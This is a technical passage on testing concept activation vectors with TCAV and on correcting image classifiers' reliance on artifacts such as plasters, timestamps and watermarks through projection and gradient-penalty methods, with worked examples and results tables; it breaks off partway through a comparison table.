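Activation maximisation creates a picture for a CAV by starting from a random image and repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever way most increases the dot product of the activations with the CAV. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted textures, corgis and huskies and found that the resulting patterns reflected the concepts. But anyone who knows that a pattern should show a corgi is likely to see one, so a better test would be to ask someone who doesn't know the label what the pattern shows.

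Pahde and colleagues looked at the units with the largest entries in a CAV and retrieved the image regions where those units were most relevant. For timestamps in skin lesion images, the pattern CAV relied on units that responded to the timestamp, while several of the filter CAV's main units responded to other things. This method examines only a few units, so it may poorly describe a concept spread over hundreds of them.

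A relevance map can show which pixels the CAV's classifier responds to. The classifier's output, *w* · *a* + *b*, is a single number, so layer-wise relevance propagation can distribute it over the image as it does a class score. In the gorilla study, the relevance for sex fell mainly on the face and on body regions that differ between the sexes. In pictures of females nursing an infant, it often fell on the infant as well. An infant is good evidence that the adult is female but isn't part of her body, so the classifier might misread a male sitting next to one. The classifier's high AUC had not revealed this shortcut.

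These maps show where the evidence is, but not which visual feature provides it. Relevance on a plaster could come from its colour, its sharp edge or its texture. In the earlier blue stole example, the map highlighted the rounded corners even at the layer where removing the CAV mainly affected the stole.

Nolting and colleagues also traced the sex direction back to its training images. An SVM's score for a new image is a sum of contributions λᵢ(*a*ᵢ · *a*), one per training image, plus a constant. Blackbacks were about four times as common among the most influential images as in the training set. But leaving out any one gorilla and retraining changed the AUC by at most 0.016, so no single gorilla was essential. For plasters, the same calculation could show whether a few near-identical photographs determine the CAV.

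### Comparing the CAV with an inserted plaster

A more direct test is to paste a plaster into a photograph, record the activations before and after, and compare the resulting shift with the CAV. Pahde and colleagues used the average cosine between the CAV and these shifts to compare methods of estimating CAVs, and an investigator can use the same measure to check a single CAV.

If the shifts differ, even the best direction can have an average cosine well below 1, so a CAV's average cosine should be compared with the highest possible value. Let *ū* be the average of the shifts after each is scaled to length one. For a CAV *v* of length one, the average cosine is *v* · *ū*, which can't exceed the length of *ū*. An average cosine of 0.45 is therefore close to the best possible if *ū* has length 0.5, but poor if it has length 0.9. A CAV can also do much better than a random vector and still align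 poorly with the shifts. After the fifth pooling layer in VGG-16, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.006 with any shift, so a cosine of 0.1 is far above chance but still means an angle of 84°.

The test depends on the quality of the editing, and pasted patches of plain skin are again a useful control. The plaster should also lie beside the lesion, since covering the lesion removes real evidence. Some of the photographs should show melanomas, because a direction that is right for moles may be wrong for melanomas.

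It may seem just as good to add the CAV to the activations, remove it again, and check that the class score recovers. But this test is circular. Let *v* have length one, and suppose we add *tv* to the activations *a* and then reset the reading along *v* to a fixed value *r*. The result is

*a* + *tv* − (*v* · *a* + *t* − *r*)*v* = *a* − (*v* · *a* − *r*)*v*.

The amount added, *t*, cancels out for any *v*, including a random one, so the recovery is not evidence that *v* represents plasters.

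If a pasted plaster causes the shift *s* instead, resetting the reading leaves *s* − (*v* · *s*)*v*, which is zero only if the CAV is parallel to the shift. If the cosine between the CAV and the shift is 0.8, 60% of the shift's length remains.

### From a gradient to a TCAV score

Once the direction has passed these checks, the investigator can test whether the class score depends on it. Suppose we move the activations of photograph *x* a small distance ε along the CAV. Activation *j* changes by ε*v*ⱼ, which changes the score by about ε*v*ⱼ times the rate at which the score responds to that activation. Adding up these changes, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives

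*S*(*x*) = lim [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

This is the conceptual sensitivity, where ∇*h* is the gradient of the head. Kim and colleagues define a class's TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score as the share of its images for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

For example, suppose the head computes *a*₁*a*₂ − 2*a*₂ from the activations of a two-unit layer. Its gradient is (*a*₂, *a*₁ − 2). With (0.6, 0.8) as the plaster direction, five photographs of moles might give these sensitivities:

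| Photograph | Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (2, 3) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class score for nearly every image, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 usually means the concept has no consistent effect.

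In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the score can only be 0 or 1, because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's 4,096 activations and so has the same gradient for every photograph. A perfect score there is no stronger evidence than a positive result on a single photograph.

The usual concept score for "melanocytic nevus" uses only photographs of moles. The investigator should also measure how sensitive the model's "melanocytic nevus" output is to the plaster concept on photographs of melanomas, because a plaster could lead the model to mistake a melanoma for a mole.

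### Repeating the test with other negatives

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, and that CAV has a TCAV score. To rule out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues recompute the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new set of random negatives each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5:

*t* = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs).

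They also halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of an ImageNet network, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but its CAVs failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

With 500 runs, even a tiny effect can pass the test. For example, an average of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a *t* of 4.5, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The positive examples also stay the same in every run, so if they contain hair along with plasters, the test will only confirm that the mixture has a consistent effect.

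The right baseline can also differ from 0.5. If the gradient is exactly zero for 20% of the images, those images never count as positive, and random directions score 0.4 on average. *Explaining Explainability* avoids this problem by using the average score of random CAVs as the baseline.

### What a count of signs hides

The TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, not on its size. If moving towards the plaster direction raises the class score at a rate of 0.001 for every photograph, the TCAV score is 1. If the rate is 10 for half the photographs and −0.01 for the other half, the TCAV score is 0.5, even though the concept has a large effect on many images. A concept with no effect gets 0, the same as one that lowers the class score for every photograph. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size.

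Counting signs also makes the score unstable. In most of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding random negative examples made the CAV steadier but hardly reduced the variation in the TCAV score. They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, its estimate is positive about half the time, however small the error becomes. They warn that an analyst could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and recommend averaging over many runs with a modest number of negatives in each.

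*α-TCAV* argues against dividing the examples among many runs, because this makes each CAV noisier. Suppose a photograph's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one CAV is trained on all the examples. The estimate then has the right sign 98% of the time. Splitting the examples into ten batches reduces the two standard deviations to 0.63, and each batch's estimate has the right sign only 74% of the time. Averaging over the batches gives a steadier result, but it understates the strength of the evidence.

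The proposed alternative is to compute one CAV from all the examples and replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(*S* / τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of that photograph's sensitivity due to the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.5 for all five moles in the example, the score is 0.63. Suppose a new set of negatives changes the sensitivity of photograph 4 from −0.2 to 0.1. The original TCAV score jumps from 0.6 to 0.8, while the smooth score rises only to 0.68. A gentler curve reproduces the average of the multi-run method from a single CAV, with a variance about a third lower.

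The smooth score still doesn't measure the size of the effect. Collecting more examples makes τ smaller, so even a sensitivity of 0.001 eventually gets a vote close to 1. It helps to also report the average sensitivity multiplied by the distance that a real plaster moves the activations. In the example, the average is 0.48 and the distance is 5, which predicts a rise of 2.4 in the class score. The gradient is only accurate locally, so it also helps to compare this prediction with the change in score that pasted plasters cause.

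### Captions that were sometimes wrong

Testing TCAV requires networks whose reliance on particular features is known. Kim and colleagues wrote a caption in each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so a network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both. They trained four networks on versions of this set with different levels of caption noise. At 0% noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

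The researchers then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy. High accuracy meant that the network could recognise the objects without captions. They compared the accuracy with TCAV scores for two kinds of concept, image and caption. They trained the image CAVs on ordinary pictures of each class, and the caption CAVs on pictures in which everything except the caption had been scrambled.

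For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the image concept had the higher TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable. TCAV therefore tracked the difference between the networks in this class, which is better evidence than a high score alone.

The accuracy test is only an approximate ground truth, because a network that can classify images without captions may still use captions when they are present. For example, it might recognise every uncaptioned cab but classify a cab captioned "cucumber" as a cucumber. Swapping the captions would test this directly.

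Another experiment on the same networks tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score. Fifty people recruited online each looked at maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. In each of six tasks, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment used two kinds of map, and whenever one kind conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

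This is strong evidence that people can't reliably judge by eye what such maps mean. The participants never had to interpret TCAV scores, so it isn't a direct comparison with TCAV. A researcher could also add up the values inside and outside the caption instead of asking people to estimate them.

TCAV helped to explain a known error in a network that graded eye damage from diabetes. The network often rated mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). Kim and colleagues found a relatively high TCAV score at level 1 for a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight. The match between the score and the errors is encouraging, but nobody changed the network to test whether the aneurysms had caused the errors.

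### Birds defined by one part

Pahde and colleagues also tested TCAV on the computer-drawn birds they used to compare estimators. A network that classifies these birds correctly must use the one part that defines each class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The researchers measured |TCAV − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5, in the last convolutional layer of three networks.

Pattern CAVs reached the maximum of 0.5 in all three networks. Filter CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier reached it in ResNet-18 but not in VGG-16 or EfficientNet-B0. The researchers multiplied the gradient by the CAV entry by entry to see where in the image the sensitivity came from. With the pattern CAV, it came from the defining part. With VGG-16's filter CAV for a wing, the wing contributed positively, but negative noise from the rest of the image outweighed it. The total was therefore negative,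 as if the wing were evidence against its own class.

Because the measure ignores the sign, a CAV that wrongly gave a negative sensitivity for every image would also score 0.5. The test includes only concepts that the networks must use, so it can't show how often TCAV reports an influence that doesn't exist.

This happened in the earlier layer with varying light, where the filter CAV gave a clear sensitivity to a concept that had no effect on the score. When the same researchers rotated the direction of the noise in a similar two-dimensional model, the filter CAV's sensitivity changed with the angle, while the pattern CAV's stayed at zero.

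### When layers disagree

TCAV scores for the same concept can contradict each other across layers. For example, a plaster CAV could have a score of 0.9 at one layer and 0.2 at the next. *Explaining Explainability* reports such contradictions in a network trained on Elements, a set of computer-drawn images of coloured and textured shapes. The concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards only in a late layer.

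The paper measures agreement between layers by taking the share of layers whose score is above the random baseline, subtracting 0.5, doubling the result and taking the absolute value. Agreement is 0.6 if four out of five layers are above the baseline, and 1 if all or none are. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Most results therefore agree across layers, but agreement was 0.5 or less for 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results, including the 5.5% and 2.1% where layers were evenly split.

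Some disagreement between CAVs at different layers is unavoidable. Two CAVs have the same effect only if moving every image along the first CAV shifts its activations in the later layer by exactly the second CAV. A single ReLU prevents this. If the first CAV adds 2 to a unit before the ReLU, the output rises by 2 when the unit starts at 1 but stays at zero when it starts at −3. The paper shows that a smooth layer could satisfy the condition only if it were linear plus a term that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV. It concludes that CAVs at different layers represent different versions of a concept, and recommends testing CAVs from several layers.

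But testing several layers doesn't show which result is right. Pasting a plaster into the image can, because it changes the class score by one definite amount. The shifts it causes at different layers are consistent, because the network computes the later one from the earlier one. If two layers give opposite TCAV scores, at least one of the CAVs must differ from the real shift, or the gradient must poorly predict the change in class score over the full shift.

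### Red triangles

If a CAV represents two concepts at once, its TCAV score combines the effects of both. *Explaining Explainability* calls this entanglement and demonstrates it with three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, every red shape was a triangle. In the third, every triangle was also red. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" increased with each version, and in the third the two CAVs pointed in almost the same direction.

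The paper then tested the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images. The paper concludes that the network probably didn't use colour and that the score for "red" was misleading.

This conclusion isn't quite secure. The perfect result shows that the network can recognise striped triangles that aren't red. But every red shape in the second version is a triangle, so the network could still treat red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Testing it on a red striped square would show whether it does.

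Concepts can also be negatively entangled. Each element can have only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often pointed away from each other, so the "red" CAV partly represented "not blue" and "not green". The paper recommends comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking that their cosine similarities make sense.

It applies this advice to a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma on ISIC 2019. The classifiers behind the CAVs for medical features such as streaks were only 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives. They reached 60–75% with negatives that lacked the feature, compared with 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. A CAV is a poor basis for a TCAV score if its classifier barely beats guessing. The new negatives also changed what the directions meant. "Regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should be opposites, but if both are compared with skin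 that has no streaks, both CAVs will include the shift for streaks in general.

### Plasters on the left

A CAV from a flattened convolutional layer can depend on where the concept appears in the examples. To check this, *Explaining Explainability* reshapes the CAV into the layer's grid and computes the length of the vector at each position. After the fifth pooling layer in VGG-16, this gives 49 lengths, each computed from 512 entries. If the lengths are near zero on the right side of the grid, gradients there have little effect on the TCAV score.

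CAVs trained on examples with stripes on one side of the image had their largest values on that side. Examples with stripes anywhere in the image gave nearly uniform maps, but these were averages over several CAVs, and a single CAV could still favour certain positions.

This dependence is a problem if it goes unnoticed, but investigators can also use it to test whether a model is sensitive to a concept's position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for those on the right often didn't differ from the random baseline, because the network had learned that position mattered. An investigator could likewise compute separate CAVs for plasters on the left and right to see whether the skin-lesion classifier responds to both.

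### Tampered examples

TCAV also depends on the honesty of whoever supplies the example images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the positive examples can reverse the result while the classifier stays the same. They made corgis appear important for recognizing honeycombs, and made scaly textures appear much less important for recognizing snakes. The changes had some effect even on networks with a different design from the one used to prepare them.

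The manipulation is a threat mainly when the person providing the examples benefits from a particular result, as in an audit. An auditor can collect examples independently and compare the resulting CAV with the one trained on the provided examples. Repeating the test with new random negatives doesn't help. Brown and Kvinge repeated their tests with 70 sets of negatives, and the false results remained.

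### Unused, hidden and redundant concepts

A linear probe can detect a concept that the classifier ignores. TCAV is meant to test whether the classifier uses the concept. Steering, as in the gorilla study, can also test this, but it needs random directions as a control, since a large enough push in any direction can change the answer.

TCAV can also miss a concept that the network uses. Suppose the head subtracts 3 from the first activation and applies a ReLU. For the bare mole at (1, 2), the output and its gradient are both zero, so this photograph counts as unaffected by plasters in the TCAV score. But a real plaster moves the activations to (4, 6), which raises the output to 1. The gradient at (1, 2) doesn't reflect this effect because the output rises only when the first activation exceeds 3.

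A positive sensitivity also doesn't show that the classifier needs the concept to reach its answer. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by erasing concepts from the activations. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all the others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some pictures of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the answer "ship".

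Testing sets of concepts matters because one concept can substitute for another. Suppose a classifier outputs "mole" if it detects either a plaster or a smooth border, and a photograph shows both. Erasing only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, even though erasing both changes the output.

The number of sets doubles with each added concept, so 15 concepts give 32,768 sets. Canizales and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer. This assumption may fail for a concept that counts against the predicted class. Their results also depend on the erasure removing only the intended concept, and they acknowledge that it doesn't always do so.

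### Checks and the failures they expose

For the plaster CAV, it is reasonable to run the checks that take little work first, and to move on to the edited photographs and erasures only if the CAV passes.

| Check | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Sort new photographs, including plasters without hair and hair without plasters | The CAV represents something that accompanies plasters |
| Make relevance maps for the CAV's classifier | The reading relies on a region outside the plaster |
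| Compare the CAV with those for related concepts | Two concepts share one direction |
| Map the CAV's length at each grid position | The CAV covers plasters in only some places |
| Recompute the CAV with independently collected positives | The original examples were altered or too narrow |
| Compare the CAV with the shift from a pasted plaster | The CAV separates the examples but points the wrong way |
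| Repeat TCAV with new negatives and with random CAVs | The score is due to chance |
| Report the average sensitivity beside the TCAV score | The effect is consistent but negligible |
| Compute TCAV at several layers | The conclusion depends on the choice of layer |
| Paste plasters onto melanomas and measure the class scores | The gradient misses or exaggerates the real effect |
| Erase plasters alone and together with other concepts | Another concept takes over when the plaster is gone |

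## Adding or removing a concept along its direction

If the checks show that a CAV represents plasters and that plasters raise the score for "melanocytic nevus", the investigator can try to make the classifier ignore them. The simplest method is to discard every photograph with a plaster and retrain, but this would lose many good examples of moles, because about half of the benign photographs in the ISIC data that Rieger and colleagues used have one. Other methods keep the photographs and change either their pixels or the activations in one layer.

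### Corrections in pixel space

An artifact stops predicting a class if it appears equally often in all classes. Anders and colleagues tested this with networks that had each been trained with one digit coloured in 20% of that digit's images. When every test image was coloured the same way, the worst networks got only about 10% right, as if they gave the same answer each time. The researchers then continued training with 20% of the images of every digit in colour. Afterwards, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones, where their accuracy was about 99%.

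They tried the same with six artifacts in ImageNet. They cut each artifact out of a photograph by hand, blended it into training images from 100 classes and trained VGG-16 for ten more epochs. A comparison network had the same extra training without the added artifact. The table compares the two on validation images that all contain the artifact.

| Artifact | Accuracy of the corrected network |
|---|---|
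| Chinese characters across cartons | Clearly higher |
| Puzzle pattern in "jigsaw puzzle" | About 50%, while the comparison network collapsed |
| Mannequin head in "stole" | Slightly higher |
| Watermark on garbage trucks | At best very slightly higher |
| Small corner watermark on cartons | No visible difference |
| Rounded corners in "stole" | No visible difference |

In the last three cases, the artifact hardly lowered the comparison network's accuracy either, so there was little to correct. The small watermark, for instance, occurs in many ImageNet classes and therefore predicts none of them well. The weak results therefore don't show that the method fails on such artifacts. For the garbage trucks, the relevance maps showed that the watermark lost influence, although the accuracy barely changed.

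Another approach is to mark the artifact's pixels in each training image with a mask and penalise the network for using them. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds to the usual training error a penalty based on how strongly the output responds to the marked pixels. Rieger and colleagues use a similar penalty with a different measure of each region's contribution. This approach requires a person to draw, or at least check, all the masks.

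Masks don't help with an artifact that has no outline. If the artifact is a brighter X-ray, the mask has to cover the whole image, and the penalty discourages the network from using the hand. Dreyer and colleagues compared RRR with corrections in a layer on artifacts with and without outlines. RRR reduced the influence of timestamps and shirt collars in VGG-16. It tended to fail on brighter X-rays and on skin photographs with a message hidden in the last binary digit of each pixel value, and the network shifted to relying on arbitrary features instead.

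A correction in a layer needs only one label per image, such as "brightened" or "not brightened". The activations of the two groups of images give a CAV, even if the artifact can't be outlined in the image. But the correction depends on the CAV being right, whereas pasting a watermark into an image adds the artifact itself.

### The projection formula

Anders and colleagues call their methods Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The simplest, Projective ClArC, sets the activations' component along the CAV to its usual value for images without the artifact.

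Let *a* be the activation vector of an image, *v* a CAV of length one, and *z* the average activation vector of images without the artifact. The corrected vector *a*′ should differ from *a* only along *v*, so

*a*′ = *a* + γ*v*

for some number γ. Its reading along *v* should equal that of *z*, so *v* · *a*′ = *v* · *z*. Taking the dot product of the first equation with *v* gives *v* · *a* + γ = *v* · *z*, because *v* · *v* = 1. Solving for γ and substituting it gives

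*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*)*v*.

Suppose an image without the artifact has activations (0.2, 0.8), which also serve as the reference *z*. The artifact changes them to (1.5, 0.8). With the exact direction, *v* = (1, 0), the reading is 1.5 instead of 0.2, so subtracting 1.3 × (1, 0) restores (0.2, 0.8).

Now suppose the CAV is 30° off, at (0.87, 0.50). The artifact image has a reading of 1.70 and the reference has 0.57, so the formula subtracts 1.13 × (0.87, 0.50), leaving about (0.53, 0.24). A quarter of the artifact's shift of 1.3 remains in the first activation, and the second activation, which the artifact did not change, has fallen from 0.8 to 0.24.

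If a CAV is off by an angle θ, a fraction sin² θ of the shift remains, and the unwanted change at right angles to it is sin θ cos θ times the shift's length.

| Error in the CAV | Artifact remaining | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3% | 17% |
| 30° | 25% | 43% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% |
| 60° | 75% | 43% |

When a CAV is off by less than 45°, removing the artifact along it distorts other features by more than the amount of the artifact left behind. A test that measures only the plaster's remaining influence would therefore miss most of the error.

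The projection also changes images without the artifact. An unusually clear mole might have activations (0.2, 1.4). Projecting along the exact direction does not change them, because their reading along (1, 0) is already 0.2. The tilted CAV gives a reading 0.3 above the reference, so projecting along it moves them to (−0.06, 1.25) and removes some of the evidence for the mole.

### Projection on skin lesions and faces

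Projective ClArC requires no training once the CAV is known. It adds a projection step after the chosen layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Anders and colleagues tested it by mixing the CAV into the activations of every image and then applying the projection. The table shows the mean probabilities at layer 10.

| Data and class | Original | CAV added | CAV added, then projected |
|---|---|---|---|
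| ISIC 2019, "melanocytic nevus" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| ISIC 2019, true class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Adience, "male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Adience, "female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The recovery on ISIC 2019 is weak evidence that the projection removed the plaster concept, because this test is circular. It does suggest that the projection did little damage to the other information in this layer. The averages can't show a benefit for melanomas with plasters, because the collection has no such images.

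On the Adience faces, the projection overcorrected, lowering the mean probability of "male" to 11 percentage points below its original value. Anders and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied heavily on shirt collars, or that the collar CAV may also include uncovered ears.

The test may explain part of the shift, because mixing in the CAV also halves the original activations. On the ordinary test photographs, the projection at layer 10 turned only 0.4% of the correct answers for men and 0.9% of those for women into wrong ones. It also corrected 8.4% of the wrong answers for men and 3.1% for women. Accuracy still fell slightly overall, because a network that is 94% accurate has far more right answers than wrong ones.

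A better test inserts the artifact in the pixels, so that the test doesn't depend on the CAV. On the coloured digits, the projected networks did better than the originals when half or all of the test images were coloured. Projecting along random vectors instead made accuracy much worse. This is surprising, because a single random direction in such a large space should carry little information about a digit. How the researchers drew or scaled the random vectors may have contributed.

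### Projecting only some photographs

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reactive ClArC, which applies the projection only when a condition is met. The condition can be that a detector finds the artifact, or that the network initially predicts the class associated with the artifact.

In the tilted CAV example, the artifact image had a reading 1.13 above the reference, and the clear mole only 0.3. If the projection applies only above 0.6, the mole keeps its activations of (0.2, 1.4). The artifact image still ends up at (0.53, 0.24), so the condition protects clean images but doesn't make the correction more accurate.

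The detector and the correction can use different vectors, so a filter CAV could find the plasters and a pattern CAV could remove them. The method's weakness is that a photograph goes uncorrected if the detector misses the plaster in it.

Applying the projection only when the classifier first predicts a benign mole addresses the most dangerous error, which is classifying a melanoma with a plaster as benign. The projection removes the plaster concept, and the remaining layers then recompute the prediction. Photographs first classified as melanoma keep that prediction.

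### Training the later layers to ignore the direction

Projection doesn't change the network's weights, so the network never learns to make better use of the lesion. Anders and colleagues note that projection therefore doesn't improve generalisation. Two other ClArC methods continue training the layers after the chosen one.

Augmentative ClArC adds the artifact to the activations of images from all classes, whereas the pixel experiments added it to the images themselves. It can use the projection formula with a different reference *z*, the average activation of images that have the artifact. In the example, (0.2, 0.8) becomes (1.5, 0.8). At first the network would classify every such image as a mole, so it needs the extra training to learn to tell lesions apart by other features.

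In the ImageNet experiments with this method, accuracy on ordinary images was no lower than after the same training without the artifact. When the researchers added the CAV to every validation image, the corrected network did far better for all four artifacts. This test uses the same CAV as the training, so it shows only that the network now ignores that vector. The relevance maps give some independent support. In a picture of a panda with a puzzle pattern, for example, the puzzle pieces had less influence after the correction and the panda's head had more.

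Right Reason ClArC, which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, adds no artifact. It penalises the network if its output changes when the activations move along the CAV. The training error becomes

*L* = *L*(classification) + λ(∇*h*(*a*) · *v*)²,

where *h* is the head and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the conceptual sensitivity from TCAV. If a class score rises at a rate of 2 along the plaster direction, the penalty is 4λ, and training can reduce it by changing the weights of the later layers.

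With several classes, penalising changes in the sum of the class scores would miss effects that cancel out. A step towards "plaster" might raise the mole score at a rate of 3 and lower the melanoma score at the same rate. The sum doesn't change, so the penalty is zero, although the plaster strongly affects the diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues therefore multiply each class score by +1 or −1 at random for each image. The combined rate is then 0 half the time and 6 or −6 the other half, so the average penalty is 18λ. In general, the average penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared rates, which is zero only if no class score changes along the direction.

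The penalty can also apply to only one class, which is useful when a concept is an artifact for that class but real evidence for another. An ordinary projection removes the concept for every class. Like TCAV, the penalty relies on a gradient, so it can miss an effect that appears only with the full shift a real plaster would cause.

### What the gradient penalty achieved

Pahde and colleagues tested this method with different CAVs on the artifacts from their comparison of estimators (timestamps, brighter X-rays and plasters). They inserted the artifact into every test image and measured accuracy. They also used relevance maps to measure the share of relevance that fell on the artifact.

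The pattern CAV worked best in VGG-16. It reduced the share of relevance on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while an SVM's filter CAV reduced it to 0.55. For plasters, the pattern CAV reduced the share from 0.51 to 0.31, and the filter CAV reduced it to 0.46. Accuracy on images without the artifact fell only slightly, from 82% to 80% for timestamps and from 83% to 82% for plasters.

The other two networks changed much less. The table gives the values before and after correction with the pattern CAV. Brightness has no region of its own, so it has no relevance share.

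| Network and artifact | Relevance on artifact | Accuracy without artifact | Accuracy with artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.30 to 0.28 | 84% to 76% | 54% to 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | – | 76% to 75% | 48% to 67% |
| ResNet-18, plaster | 0.26 to 0.26 | 84% to 83% | 79% to 79% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 to 0.52 | 87% to 86% | 55% to 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | – | 79% to 74% | 46% to 61% |
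| EfficientNet-B0, plaster | 0.37 to 0.34 | 87% to 84% | 82% to 79% |

In EfficientNet-B0, the correction for plasters lowered accuracy both with and without the artifact. Before the correction, pasted plasters had lowered this network's accuracy by only five percentage points, so there was little to gain. Pahde and colleagues add that their automatic method for cutting out and pasting plasters makes errors.

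The two measures of success don't always agree. In ResNet-18, the relevance on the timestamp hardly changed, but accuracy with timestamps rose by 19 points. Accuracy matters more if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, yet judging by the relevance map alone, the correction would have seemed to fail. The network in the same row also lost the most accuracy on ordinary photographs, eight points. With the SVM's CAV it lost only two points, but accuracy with timestamps rose only to 59%.

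The pattern CAV wasn't always the best choice. For brighter X-rays in ResNet-18, logistic regression brought accuracy with the artifact to 74%, compared with 67% for the pattern CAV. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact in this case.

They also measured whether the corrected networks were still sensitive to the shift that an inserted artifact actually causes. This is a stricter test than measuring sensitivity to the CAV, since the training had already reduced that sensitivity. EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity to the timestamp shift fell only from 0.39 to 0.38 on the |TCAV − 0.5| scale, which they also used for the birds.

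### How a removed concept can return

The network learned the artifact because plasters predict "melanocytic nevus" in the training data, and neither a projection nor a gradient penalty changes this correlation. If training continues on that data, the network can start using plasters again in another way.

Suppose plasters move the activations of a two-unit layer by (1, 0), and a projection after the layer resets the first activation. The later layers can no longer detect plasters. But if the earlier layers are still learning, the training error will fall if their filters change slightly so that plasters also raise the second activation. Further steps might turn the shift into (1, 0.5). The projection still removes the first part, but the remaining (0, 0.5) lets the later layers detect plasters again. The CAV matched the plaster direction when the investigator computed it, but training has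 since changed that direction.

This is why Dreyer and colleagues freeze the chosen layer and all earlier ones during training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* recommends the same for training after a projection. Freezing these layers keeps each photograph's activations there the same, so the artifact's direction can't change.

Freezing doesn't help if the CAV was inaccurate from the start. With the CAV that was 30° off, the artifact image ended up at (0.53, 0.24) instead of (0.2, 0.8). The difference, (0.33, −0.56), is half as long as the original shift and would be the same for every image with the artifact. Later layers that keep learning from biased data could use this difference as a new sign of the artifact. The same could happen if blue and green plasters have different directions and the projection removes only their average.

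To look for such remnants, one can train a new linear probe on the projected activations. If the probe still detects plasters in new photographs, the information is available to the later layers. Failure is less conclusive, because later layers can also use information that no hyperplane separates.

### Five corrections compared on scarce data

The researchers who propose a correction usually also choose the tests for it. The reproducibility study independently compares five methods under difficult conditions. It uses the four datasets from its test of SpRAy, each in two versions, and 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The follicle task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Some versions of the other four datasets have ten images in each rare combination of class and artifact, eight for training and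 two for validation.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each version and then applied the five methods to it:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from all four combinations of class and artifact.
- Group DRO continues to train the whole network and gives more weight to combinations with large errors.
- Projective ClArC applies the projection, here followed by a short training of the later layers.
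- Right Reason ClArC penalises the gradient along the CAV.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then labels the new picture. If only the artifact has changed, the teacher keeps the old label and the picture joins the training set.

The score is the average of the accuracies on the four combinations. A network that relies only on the artifact might get both common combinations right and both rare ones wrong, and so score 50%. The table shows four of the nine versions, and the last column averages all nine.

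| Method | Background brightness, two rare combinations | Gender, two rare combinations | Hospital's colour cast, one rare combination | Follicle size | All nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 72.7% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 73.1% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 73.0% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
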